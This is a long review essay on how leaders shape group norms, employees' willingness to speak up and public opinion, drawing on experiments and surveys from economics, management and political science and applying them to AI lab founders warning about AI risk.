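Galeotti and colleagues call leaders autocratic if they followed their own preferences and democratic if they followed the majority's. The timing of the norm change depended on which kind of leader a group had. Suppose 12 people in a group of 20 now want the new norm, but the leader still prefers the old one. A democratic leader would move the group to the new norm, while an autocratic one would delay the change until she preferred it too. If an autocratic leader came to prefer the new norm before most of the group did, she would move them earlier than they wanted.

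In a follow-up experiment, letting people communicate with their peers made leaders more democratic, so the group also influenced its leader. Staff who argue about AI risk among themselves might have a similar effect on an executive who is listening.

In these experiments, everyone, including the leader, gains from the new norm once preferences have changed. So, as in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, the leader has no reason to hold the group back on purpose, but a lab founder may have one.

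### Leading by example

Economists have more often studied leadership with a public goods game, in which everyone is tempted to let others contribute. For example, four people might each get 20 tokens, which they can keep or put in a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every member, so if all four give everything, each ends up with 32. But a person gets back only 0.4 of each token she gives, so she does better by keeping her tokens, whatever the others do. The leader in these experiments is the person who gives first, while the others watch.

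Gächter and Renner (2018), in *Leaders as role models and ‘belief managers’ in social dilemmas*, had people repeatedly play a social dilemma game, with and without a leader. Leaders strongly influenced how much followers gave at the start and how much they expected each other to give. In later rounds, followers paid more attention to other followers' past contributions than to the leader's current one. A leader who gave little at first could therefore do little to raise followers' contributions by giving more later.

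A leader's example can change both of the expectations that Bicchieri distinguishes. The Nottingham School of Economics gives the example that when politicians and managers evade taxes or take bribes, people may do the same and believe that others will too. Beliefs about what others will do soon stop depending on the leader, because followers can check them against each other's conduct.

This qualifies Acemoglu and Jackson's model, in which people hear only rumours about what ordinary members did. If people can observe their colleagues directly, a founder's speech from three years ago probably matters less to them than what happened to the last five people who complained.

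A leader's example also seems to have less influence when group members have different stakes. Yu and Kocher (2020) ran a public goods game in which some people benefited more than others from the pot. Leaders had only a small effect on what the group gave, whether they volunteered or were appointed by the experimenters, with no significant difference between the two. Yu and Kocher suggest that leaders in such groups need tools besides their example. *Leader-Selection Mechanisms and Matching Protocols in Public Goods Games* (2026), however, argues from earlier studies that a leader's effect depends heavily on how she got the role. AI lab founders mostly chose themselves, so it would be useful to know which view is right.

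These weak effects don't contradict the strong ones Galeotti and colleagues found, because the groups faced different problems. Someone who prefers green wants to choose it as soon as she expects enough others to, so a leader only has to change what she expects. In a public goods game, by contrast, a player would rather keep her tokens even if she is certain that everyone else will give.

Speaking out about AI has elements of both. A researcher who is afraid of being the only critic may speak once she expects others to join her, and a founder can help by making it obvious that they will. The founder's example will probably have less effect on a colleague who also wants the company to slow down but would rather let someone else upset the investors while he waits for his shares.

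### News of what other people think

All of these experiments used payments to give people artificial preferences. Bursztyn and colleagues instead studied people's real opinions about immigration, and compared what people did in private with what they did when others might see.

Between August and October 2018, researchers surveyed 1,600 people in the Pittsburgh metropolitan area. Donald Trump had won the area in the 2016 election, but Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city, so the researchers could truthfully tell half the participants that Trump had won locally and the other half that Clinton had. They then asked each participant to authorise a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform. The donation cost participants nothing, and authorising it earned them an extra dollar. To make the organisation's position clear, the researchers quoted its founder,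 who wrote that European-American society needed "a European-American majority, and a clear one at that".

Half the participants also read that a website for people in the survey would report the results only as percentages. The others read that it would show their individual decisions, with a hint that their names might appear. (In fact the site identified nobody.)

| What participants heard | Donated when the choice was private | Donated when the choice seemed public |
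|---|---|---|
| Clinton won locally | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won locally | 31% | 33% |

The news about the election raised the share of people who donated in public from 20% to 33%, but made no difference to private donations. Judging by the 30% who donated in private, about a third of the willing donors in the Clinton group held back when they thought others could see. Hearing that Trump had won removed this reluctance, and there is no sign that it made anybody more hostile to immigrants.

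The news seems to have worked by changing what people thought their neighbours believed. Participants who heard that Trump had won guessed on average that 50% of local voters agreed with a strongly anti-immigrant statement, while those who heard that Clinton had won guessed 43%. Bursztyn and colleagues asked for these guesses after the donation, so some people may have adjusted their guesses to justify what they had just done.

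The table alone can't show whether Trump's victory removed a stigma or Clinton's created one. An earlier experiment, run around the 2016 election, suggests that Trump's victory removed one. Just before the vote, people who had heard nothing about Trump's popularity donated less often when a surveyor would know than when their choice was private. The gap disappeared among those who learned that he was popular, and among everyone in the week after he won.

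Bursztyn and colleagues then looked at how people treat someone who has expressed such a view. In November 2018 they recruited 1,830 self-identified Democrats and gave each $2 to split with one of the Pittsburgh donors, who had no say in the split (a dictator game). Each Democrat learned whether the donor came from an area that Trump or Clinton had won, and whether the donor had expected the decision to donate to be private or public.

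On average, the Democrats gave $0.88 to public donors from an area that Trump had won, $0.81 to public donors from an area that Clinton had won, and $0.78 to private donors from either kind of area. The difference between $0.88 and $0.81 is only borderline statistically significant, but the share of Democrats who gave nothing differed more clearly. Only 8% refused to share with a public donor from a Trump area, compared with 18% to 22% in the other three cases. The Democrats were more forgiving when the donor might only have been trying to fit in, which private donors had no reason to do.

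Suppose a lab ran the same comparison, using a public letter calling for slower development and an anonymous vote on the same text. If the share of staff who had signed the letter rose from 20% to 33% after the founder endorsed it, while support in the anonymous vote stayed at 30%, the founder would have changed what staff were willing to say but not what they thought. If anonymous support also rose, the founder would have persuaded some of them.

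### A court ruling

A leader's statement gives one person's view, unlike an election result, which is direct evidence of what many people think. The US Supreme Court's five-to-four ruling in favour of same-sex marriage in June 2015 was closer to a leader's statement. Nine judges are not a sample of the public, so people might have concluded nothing about their neighbours' views from the ruling.

Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the ruling. Respondents saw other Americans as more supportive of same-sex marriage after the ruling than before it, but their own attitudes didn't change.

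Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck had also run an experiment in which they presented a favourable decision as likely to some participants. This changed both participants' perceptions of the norm and their own attitudes, so the two were less clearly separated than in Pittsburgh. The survey had no comparison group, because the whole country heard about the ruling at the same time. Respondents also saw the celebrations and news coverage that followed, so some of the change may have come from watching other people's reactions.

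Still, an institution can apparently change what people believe about each other without special knowledge of public opinion. A well-known lab founder may be able to do the same, particularly among outsiders who assume he speaks for his staff.

### Careers, bosses and time

The students in San Diego earned $36.10 on average for a session of less than 75 minutes, whereas a lab employee may be risking her career. Larger sums alone need not change the result, because the tipping threshold depends only on the ratio of b to p. However, losing a job is probably a much larger penalty, relative to the benefit of speaking freely, than a mismatch was for the students. Tripling the penalty in the baseline groups would raise the threshold only from 43% to about 48%, but the first person to move would have to believe that she was bringing the change forward by about 20 rounds instead of six. Founders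 and very sought-after researchers, who have less to fear, would then matter even more as first movers than the experiments suggest.

The penalties also differed because they depended on being out of step with other students, so once most students had moved to green, the penalties fell on those still choosing blue. An employer can keep punishing critics even after they have become the majority. Bursztyn and colleagues mention historical research on another way to change a norm, in which powerful people refuse to carry out the punishments that sustain it, with Genoese merchants as one example. A chief executive who declines to fire a critic does something similar, but none of these experiments on norm change tested this.

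Members of the laboratory groups were mostly strangers, and their leaders had no history with them. *Leaders in Social Movements* (Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with real union leaders in Myanmar. One experiment randomly assigned leaders to workers' discussions of an upcoming negotiation over the national minimum wage, and the leaders built consensus around the union's preferred policy. Another imitated a decision about whether to join a collective action, and leaders got more people to take part by helping them coordinate. So leaders' influence extends beyond experiments in which students choose colours. The union leaders also had more ability than other workers and personalities better suited to influencing people, yet earned lower wages. Their low pay may have made them more credible, and a founder with billions of dollars in shares would find it harder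 to gain credibility that way.

The passage of time is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. One that ends after an hour cannot test Acemoglu and Jackson's prediction about recruits who arrive years later, or show that private opinions stay fixed. Bursztyn and colleagues found no change in private donations, but they thought that people who keep hearing a newly acceptable view might eventually share it.

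## Studies of leaders and staff in ordinary workplaces

In *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, an experiment inside companies, Coutifaris and Grant (2022) tested two ways for managers to make their teams feel safer about speaking up, and checked on the teams a year later.

### Admitting to criticism

Managers who want honest comments are usually told to ask for them. Coutifaris and Grant randomly assigned some managers in several companies to do that and others to talk about criticism they had already received. The second group told their teams about a time when criticism had helped them and what they were now trying to improve, according to strategy+business' *Building a culture of learning at work* (2021), an extract from a book by Grant. For instance, a manager might say that her last team was right to complain that she interrupted people, and that she is still working on it.

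After a week, managers who had asked for criticism had raised their teams' reported psychological safety more than managers who had talked about past criticism. A year later, only the teams whose managers had talked about past criticism still felt safer as a result.

Coutifaris and Grant interviewed managers and employees two years after the experiment to find out why. Some managers who asked for criticism became defensive when they heard it. Others found it useless or felt unable to act on it, so they stopped asking and their staff stopped offering. Managers who had described their own faults had publicly committed themselves to hearing more criticism. Their staff also knew what the managers were trying to improve, which made the comments more useful. Many of these managers set up regular occasions for criticism, such as monthly sessions where everyone reported on their goals. This was awkward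 at first, and some employees suspected their managers of fishing for compliments. But Beasley points out in *Should you be forthcoming about your shortcomings?* that the managers' reputation for competence didn't suffer.

The result is better supported than the explanation, which relies on people's memories of why things turned out as they did. If the explanation is right, a single speech can have only a limited effect. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, one public act can sustain a norm for years because everybody remembers it, but these managers seem to have needed to keep repeating theirs.

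Grant later tested the idea across the Gates Foundation, which he was advising. Melinda Gates read harsh comments from staff surveys aloud on camera and responded to them. Grant and his colleagues randomly assigned some employees to watch this video and others to watch her talk in general terms about the culture she wanted, while a third group saw neither. Those who saw her respond to criticism were the most eager to recognise and work on their own shortcomings. Grant also thought that staff became less afraid to take problems to senior leaders, but this seems to be his impression as an adviser. The evidence suggests that a lab founder who reads out the angriest comments on the company's safety record would do more to encourage openness than one who says he values it.

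However, feeling safe doesn't give people a reason to challenge anyone. Grant argues that organisations must also judge how people reached a decision, and that many judge only the outcome. If a lab rushes its safety tests and the launch goes well, managers who also look at the process would call the launch lucky. Managers who look only at the outcome will count it as a success, and an engineer who complains about the rush will look foolish.

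### One-to-one meetings

*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports a larger trial at Sandoz/Novartis, a global healthcare company. The researchers randomly divided about 1,000 teams, with more than 7,000 employees, into three groups. For six weeks in autumn 2021, the company encouraged managers in two of the groups to meet each team member individually every week. It suggested that one group discuss what mattered to employees personally, such as career hopes or life outside work, and that the other discuss obstacles to their work, such as competing goals or bad software. The remaining managers heard only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

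Before and after the six weeks, employees rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that their team valued different perspectives and that they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues. The starting average was about 83. The company released a team's results only if at least five members had answered, which left 508 teams for the main comparison. The table shows how many points each kind of meeting added, compared with the teams whose managers got no advice.

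| Psychological safety at the start | Meetings about personal needs | Meetings about tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of teams | +4.4 | +0.4 |
| Middle third | +2.4 | +3.0 |
| Highest third | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| All teams | +1.8 | +0.8 |

The four largest gains are statistically significant, but the other figures could easily be due to chance. Castro and colleagues conclude that a manager whose team feels unsafe should first show interest in people as individuals, and that talking about obstacles at work helps once there is some trust. The safest teams already scored above 90, so they had little room to improve. In a 2025 revision, Castro and colleagues add that the meetings worked especially well in teams made up mostly of men and under junior leaders.

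The average gain of 1.8 points was only 16% of a standard deviation, but the managers had received only a few emails and a one-page guide, which they were free to ignore. Those who were told to ask about personal needs held roughly a quarter more one-to-one meetings. Because the emails were assigned at random, the gain can't be due to relaxed teams making their managers behave better. *Effectiveness of a Group-Based Psychological Safety Intervention to Prevent Workplace Bullying* reports another trial, in which employees' sense of safety with their supervisors rose by a similarly modest 0.22 standard deviations.

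The company also asked employees whether they felt free to speak their minds in the organisation as a whole without fear of negative consequences. The average answer was 74 at the start, and neither kind of meeting raised it detectably. Castro and colleagues take this to mean that better relations within a team don't automatically spread beyond it. But the margin of error includes a gain as large as the one within teams. If there really was no gain, a lab could have many considerate managers and still have staff who fear what the founders might do.

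### Donations that follow the chief executive

Founders are more like chief executives than team managers. Researchers can't randomly assign chief executives to large companies, so Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang (2020) used public records of US political donations in *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* They found that from 1999 to 2014, employees of large listed companies gave about three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates.

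A 2017 version of the paper covers 2,181 companies and 4,606 candidates. On average, a company's employees together gave a candidate $784 in a two-year election cycle, and $1,468 more if the chief executive had also donated to that candidate. The same individuals also gave more to candidates the chief executive supported than to others, so Babenko and colleagues could rule out fixed differences between people as the whole explanation.

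Selection or a common interest could still produce much of this. But suppose a chief executive and her staff all give to Republicans, then she retires at 65 and someone who supports Democrats succeeds her. The next day, the company has nearly the same staff and the same interests. If the staff then start giving to the successor's candidates, it is much more likely that they are following the chief executive.

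Babenko and colleagues studied 1,023 changes of chief executive. Before the change, employees gave more to candidates the outgoing chief executive supported than to those the successor supported. Afterwards, their donations to each of the successor's candidates rose by $1,322 on average, and donations to each of the predecessor's fell by $413. A company might replace its chief executive because its politics or business had already shifted, so they also looked separately at 302 cases in which the outgoing chief executive had died or had left at 65 or over, and found a similar pattern.

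The effect was about a third smaller among employees who had donated both before and after the change of chief executive. Most of it therefore came from the same people giving to different candidates. The remaining third reflects changes in who donated. Some of that is probably due to people joining and leaving the company, but a new chief executive may also persuade someone who has never donated to start.

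The old chief executive left to retire, but the board may have chosen the successor because their politics suited the direction the company was already taking. Employees' donations to the two sets of candidates had moved in parallel before the change, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

It is harder to tell whether the employees changed their minds. The government publishes the name and employer of anyone who gives a candidate more than $200, so a boss can look up who has donated to whom. At Murray Energy, a coal company, no employee had given to Rick Perry's presidential campaign before the chief executive held a fundraiser for him in September 2011. Immediately afterwards, employees gave almost $100,000. A former employee later sued, claiming the company had fired her for not donating to the chief executive's preferred candidates. Babenko and colleagues say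 they can neither prove nor rule out coercion.

Where the previous chief executive had given to nobody, about 70% of the effect on donations came from employees who had earlier donated to both parties. Employees who had given only to the party the new chief executive opposed didn't appear to change. This pattern would be expected if the chief executive's choice worked as an elite cue, since people without a firm allegiance have the most use for one. But Kuran's model predicts the same pattern from social pressure, because someone with no strong preference gives up little by going along with the boss. An anonymous ballot of the same employees would help separate the two explanations, as it did in the imaginary lab whose founder endorsed an open letter.

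### What happens to those who disagree

Employees whose donations went against the chief executive's preferences were more likely to leave. Fedaseyeu and colleagues, summarising the same study for the business school CEIBS, wrote that they couldn't distinguish people who resigned from people the company fired.

Departures can make a company look more united even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that half of a company's 100 employees agree with a new chief executive and half disagree. If 20 of those who disagree leave and the company replaces them with people who agree, support rises from 50% to 70%. If half of the replacements disagree, it still rises to 60%.

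If those who stay think that the company pushed their colleagues out, they may also keep quiet, and selection and influence then work together.

Some people may leave because disagreeing with their manager makes their work harder. Delfino and Espinosa (2025), in *Value Dissonance at Work*, found that employees of a large bank performed worse when they did not share their manager's values. The effect was stronger on objective measures of productivity than on subjective evaluations, so the managers were probably not just giving lower ratings to people who disagreed with them. A mismatch with the bank's own values did not explain the result, which suggests that an employee who accepts a company's mission may still struggle under a manager with different values.

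### Why employees keep quiet

Donations show that staff follow a chief executive, but give little evidence of why someone with a concern would keep it to herself. Researchers have mostly studied that question through interviews and surveys. Detert and Treviño (2010), in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, interviewed 89 people at a multinational technology company. They chose two manufacturing units and two research units that had scored very differently on survey questions about speaking up.

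Employees who explained why they did or didn't speak up mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss, according to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, a summary of the study. They had heard stories about these leaders but had also met them, because senior managers often gathered information or solved problems by dealing directly with staff several levels down.

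Employees' reasons for keeping quiet depended on the leader's rank. With their immediate boss, they mentioned futility almost twice as often as fear, usually because they thought the boss lacked the power to do anything. With more senior leaders, fear was more common, and those who thought speaking was futile expected the leader not to care. Much of the fear was automatic deference to authority rather than a response to how a particular leader had behaved, so a friendly senior manager could act just as an approachable supervisor does and still make people nervous.

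Hotlines, ombudspeople and open-door policies may increase this fear, because offering special protection for speaking up implies that speaking up is dangerous. "Who pays the ombudsman's salary?" one employee asked. This suggests that a lab's founders shouldn't expect a new reporting channel to reassure anyone by itself. But the interviews can't show how many people would have kept quiet without a hotline, so they don't justify abolishing one.

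Detert and Treviño also argue that the leaders who matter most are those who can resolve a unit's main uncertainties. In their study, these were plant directors in manufacturing and divisional leaders in research. At an AI lab, they might be the head of research who allocates computing power or the executive who decides whether a model is safe to release, even if the founder is far more famous.

Employees may have learned some reasons to keep quiet before they met any of these people. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) described how people at work often take for granted that they shouldn't embarrass the boss in public, go over the boss's head, or raise a problem without solid data or a solution. The last belief would be a particular obstacle for someone worried about AI. A researcher who fears that a future model will escape human control can't demonstrate the problem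 the way a programmer can often reproduce a bug, so she may keep quiet until the evidence is better, even if her boss would have welcomed the warning.

Leaders also listen to some employees more than others. MacMillan and colleagues (2020) studied 55 leaders and 214 employees, and found that leaders took more interest in warnings about threats when they came from high-ranking employees, at least among employees they weren't close to. Higher-ranking employees were also among the most likely to prioritize giving such warnings. If a lab's executives hear mainly from senior staff, they could easily think junior staff have no worries.

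Middle managers may pass on a leader's influence or block it. *How Low Does Ethical Leadership Flow?* (Mayer and colleagues, 2009) surveyed people in 195 departments. Departments whose top managers had a better reputation for ethical conduct reported less misbehaviour, and the link ran through immediate supervisors. This fits the healthcare trial, where a supervisor's attention improved things within a team. Detert and Treviño's interviews suggest that senior leaders also have a direct effect, at least on whether people dare to speak.

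Surveys like this one can't establish that the leaders caused what their staff did. Supervisors may behave better when their staff do, or a company's prosperity may make it easier for both to behave well. Ratings can also be biased when the same people describe the leader and themselves. *Humble Leadership, Psychological Safety, Knowledge Sharing, and Follower Creativity* reports a survey of teams at 50 software firms in Guangdong, China. Employees rated how humble their leader was, and three months later rated their own psychological safety. Someone who likes her job may give high ratings both times, even three months apart.

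Coutifaris and Grant first found that board members rated top teams as safer when chief executives asked for criticism, and also when they talked about criticism they had received. Their later experiment supported only the second practice as a lasting remedy, so the correlations alone were not enough reason to recommend both.

### When staff can walk out

Good AI researchers are scarce, so they can disagree with the boss more safely, but they can also leave more easily. Someone who disagrees with the founder of an ordinary company may have to stay and pretend to agree, whereas a sought-after AI researcher can join a rival. The staff who remain at a lab are therefore more likely to have agreed with the founder already. This makes their agreement weaker evidence that the founder influenced them than it would be at a company whose employees cannot easily find other jobs.

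Someone who has already sold shares worth millions of dollars can afford to be fired, but a colleague with the same job title who hasn't sold their shares may have more to lose than an ordinary employee.

Some evidence suggests that lab staff would rely less than other employees on their leaders for political information. Babenko and colleagues also used a survey of 5,677 employees at companies with employee share ownership, and found that people were about 12.6% more likely to say they had voted in 2000 if their chief executive had donated to a candidate in their district. Almost all of this difference came from less wealthy employees and those without a degree. The chief executives may not have caused it, since they might donate where a close race was already bringing people out to vote. Well-educated staff can be influenced too, as lawyers and software engineers were among the most common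 occupations in the donation records. At a lab, safety researchers who have thought about AI risk for years are probably hard to sway, while colleagues in sales or finance may be more open to the founder's view.

The healthcare trial may also be a poor guide to labs where people debate freely. If researchers there already feel safe with their own teams, those teams resemble the third of trial teams that gained nothing from extra meetings. The researchers may be much less comfortable on a company-wide Slack channel, because the senior leaders whom Detert and Treviño's interviewees feared most could read everything posted there.

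All these studies of speaking up concern what employees say inside the company. A manager who has earned a researcher's trust can make it easier for her to tell him that a model is dangerous. He can do much less for her if she posts the same thing on X, because investors and journalists will read it and people far above him will decide how the company responds.

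## How outsiders take cues from prominent people

Members of the public can usually say what they like about AI without risking their jobs, so they don't need a lab leader to make them feel safe. But they know far less about AI than lab staff do, so they have more reason to adopt the view of a prominent person they trust. This may be sensible, as it often is when a patient trusts a doctor.

Political scientists disagree about how often people form opinions this way. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) contrast two accounts of how politicians influence voters. In the *elite persuasion* account, which they associate with Zaller (1992), among others, politicians change minds by arguing that a policy fits values voters already hold. In the *position adoption* account, which they associate with Gabriel Lenz's 2012 book *Follow the Leader?*,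 voters often adopt a politician's position because of who holds it, even without a persuasive argument.

Suppose a lab's chief executive says that AI development should slow down because nobody knows how to control the next models. A voter persuaded by the argument would have found it just as convincing in an anonymous leaflet, while a voter who adopted the position because it was his would have needed only a headline stating his view.

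In ordinary politics, it is hard to tell whether people are following a politician or are persuaded by the politician's arguments, because politicians usually state a position and argue for it at the same time. For example, people who watched the debates between Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford tended to adopt their favoured candidate's view on unemployment insurance, but they could have done so for either reason. Broockman and Butler think that studies like Lenz's, which track the same people over time, have the same problem.

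### Letters with and without reasons

To separate the two, Broockman and Butler got eight Democratic state legislators in the Midwest to randomize what they wrote to their constituents. For each legislator, the researchers picked four positions that were probably unpopular in the district and surveyed voters about them. The legislators then wrote to each voter only about positions the voter did not already share. A week after the letters arrived, interviewers phoned the voters again for what looked like an unrelated survey.

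In the first study, one legislator wrote to about half of 1,146 voters in 2013 and sent the rest nothing. Of the 395 who answered the second survey, those he had written to were 6.5 percentage points more likely than the others to agree with him on the issue in the letter. Just over half of those he had written to remembered hearing from him that year, compared with 20% of the others. If the letter influenced only the additional 30% or so who noticed it, it persuaded about one in five of them.

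That letter included short arguments, so in 2014 seven other legislators varied the reasons they gave. Some voters got a letter about local services that mentioned no policy. A second group got the legislator's position with little more than an assertion that it would do good, and a third got the same position with full arguments. For example, on a proposed state pension plan, the letter with full arguments described how well the existing plan for government workers had done and how few Americans had any retirement savings. The table shows how each letter changed voters' views compared with the letter that mentioned no policy.

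| Letter | Average shift (0 = disagrees with legislator, 1 = agrees) | Share who agreed | Share who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position with minimal reasons | +0.039 | +4.5 points | −7.1 points |
| Position with full arguments | +0.022 | +3.2 points | −3.5 points |

Only the 0.039 shift and the 7.1-point fall are statistically significant. The full arguments seem to have done slightly worse than the bare assertions, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and Broockman and Butler detected no benefit from giving reasons. The issues included the minimum wage, marijuana and driving licences for undocumented immigrants, so voters weren't only deferring on obscure technical questions. Stating a position didn't seem to hurt voters' opinions of the legislators either. Voters who had disagreed with the position in the letter rated the legislator no worse than similar voters did when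 their letter mentioned no policy.

The effects were small after one week, and the letters didn't include opposing arguments. Fewer than half of the voters answered the second survey, and those who did were older than the rest. Some voters may also have skipped the arguments in the letters. Broockman and Butler regard that as largely consistent with position adoption, since voters who skipped the arguments and still changed their minds did so without needing them.

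### A president against the scientists

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, contradicted expert advice by publicly dismissing the risks and advising against isolation. *More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2023) used location data from about 60 million mobile phones to compare how people responded in places where he had strong support and places where he had less.

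In an earlier working paper, Ajzenman and colleagues found that social distancing in pro-government areas had not diverged significantly from that in other areas before Bolsonaro spoke. Afterwards, people in pro-government areas distanced less, and credit card spending rose immediately. The effect came mainly from areas with more local media, active Twitter accounts and a larger share of evangelical Christians, an important group of his voters.

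The whole country faced the same epidemic, so a common shock could explain the result only if it affected the president's strongholds differently at just the moment he spoke. Influence is therefore a much better explanation here than in most cases where a leader and his followers agree. But phone location data don't show why people went out. The president's supporters may have concluded that the virus was harmless, or they may have been tired of staying at home and felt free to go out once he approved.

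Lab leaders can also confuse outsiders by asking for caution while they race ahead. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that the industry was doing this and that nobody in it seemed willing to slow down. The Brazilian study helps little in predicting how outsiders react to such a leader, because Bolsonaro was not urging caution while acting recklessly.

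### The same claim about AI from different people

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people respond differently to the same warning about AI when it is attributed to a lab chief executive, a lab employee, an academic or a politician. The closest studies compare other sources or other kinds of claim.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Most of them read a short text, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet, saying that AI saves energy or that it consumes a great deal. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Compared with people who read nothing, those who read the favourable text gave ratings about 20 points higher, whichever source was named. The unfavourable text lowered ratings by 28 points when attributed to a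 scientist and by 30 when attributed to the news. The named source made a significant difference to only one of many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many outcomes that result could easily be due to chance.

However, the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so participants may have been trusting scientists in both cases. Neither messenger obviously stood to gain from being believed, whereas a chief executive might.

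*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found much the same about authorship, though not for claims about AI. In the experiment, 1,601 people read an argument for a policy. The experimenters told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The arguments moved people's support by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference.

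The source of an argument had little effect in these two experiments, whereas Broockman and Butler found that reasons hardly mattered. The results are compatible, because people who know they are in a study and have a full argument in front of them have less need to rely on who is making it. Someone opening a letter may read only the first few lines. Most outsiders probably come across a lab leader's warning as a headline, which is more like getting a letter than taking part in a survey experiment.

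A politician's name can affect support for a proposal when people already have feelings about that politician. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) polled 1,690 American adults on a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Some respondents, chosen at random, were told that the idea was linked to Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it, a difference that might be chance. Among Republicans, support was 59% without his name and 48% with it. In WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014), Butler said he would expect larger effects from officials more prominent than state legislators. The Sanders result suggests that those larger effects may sometimes reduce support for the politician's position.

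People who know little about AI probably depend most on cues, and some evidence supports this. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, adults who knew less about current AI were more likely to rely on AI companies for guidance on its development. Overall, respondents trusted university researchers, international bodies and independent journalists, among others, on safety, while one in five trusted nobody.

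*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. The median estimate of that risk, if AI development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people new to the subject shifted the most. But the audience had chosen to attend, and the survey had no comparison group. The audience also heard the arguments and the speaker together, so the survey can't show which of the two changed people's views.

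### Candour, marketing or a bid for rules

A chief executive who warns about AI also makes money from it. Outsiders may think he is being honest, but they may also suspect him of advertising, since a product that could endanger the world must be powerful, and that attracts investors. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, makes a similar point about forecasts of mass unemployment, which may help justify the companies' valuations.

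Or he may want rules that his company can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues discuss this kind of danger as *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to serve private interests over the public's.

Only a minority of Americans seem to think AI leaders' warnings are a marketing stunt. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026, in which 26% held that view and about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore takes this to mean that the public believes what AI leaders say. That goes too far, because a single poll can't show who or what changed people's minds. They could have become afraid after watching films or reading about the attack on Hugging Face.

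Americans are more suspicious of the rules that companies propose. In June 2026, 43% said these were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Another 15% said both equally, and 33% didn't know enough to say. Differences in wording or dates may explain some of the gap between the two polls. But a voter can also consistently believe that a founder is frightened and that his lobbyists are serving the shareholders' interests.

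Many people haven't decided what to think of the industry's motives. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), 5% of respondents said the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 37% said they did not, and 54% said they didn't know enough to say. These undecided people are probably the easiest to influence, whether by a chief executive's warning or by a commentator who calls it a stunt.

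Frightening people isn't obviously good marketing, though. Angelo reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called some of the talk about AI irresponsible and wanted companies to explain its benefits better. In a recent NBC News poll, 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. A man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and the authorities found a manifesto in which he warned of human extinction. If alarming the public reliably helped sales, Lehane would have had little reason to complain. Still, a warning that turns voters against the industry may impress investors.

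Several lab heads signed a statement warning of extinction risk in 2023, before the labs prepared to sell shares to the public. The labs were already raising private money then, so the timing is only weak evidence against a commercial motive.

It may be easier to check whether a founder is seeking favourable rules, because anyone can read a proposal and work out who would pay for it. A costly licence for every developer would suit a large company. A duty that applied only to the most advanced models would fall mainly on the company proposing it, so it would be better evidence that the founder meant what he said.

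### Warnings that cost something

A warning is good evidence of fear only if someone who wasn't afraid would be much less likely to give it. In symbols,

odds of fear after the act = odds of fear before × P(act | afraid) / P(act | not afraid).

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a chief executive really fears his company's technology. She believes that 80% of frightened executives would issue a warning, and that 60% of the others would do so for publicity. Hearing a warning should raise her estimate only to 36%. If he instead does something expensive that 30% of frightened executives but only 3% of the others would do, her estimate should rise to 81%. If he doesn't do it, her estimate should fall only from 30% to 24%, because most frightened executives wouldn't do it either.

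*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes a proposal by Dario Amodei to give independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so that they could monitor safety from inside. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this, which may show that they are worried about safety. But the promise requires little of them until the evaluators arrive, and a company that wasn't worried might make it for the good press. It would be stronger evidence of concern if the evaluators were free to publish what they found, since that might embarrass the company or delay a product.

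In September 2026 the four biggest labs also endorsed a slower pace of development and said they would put safety ahead of growth "even at a cost", as *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) put it. But a lab's main fear about slowing down is losing ground to its rivals, and none of the four would lose ground to the others if they all slowed down together. A joint slowdown might even suit the companies that are already ahead. A lab that slowed down alone would give much stronger evidence of its sincerity. However, a founder who sincerely believes that his rivals are more reckless might refuse to slow down alone for that reason, so refusing doesn't prove that he is bluffing.

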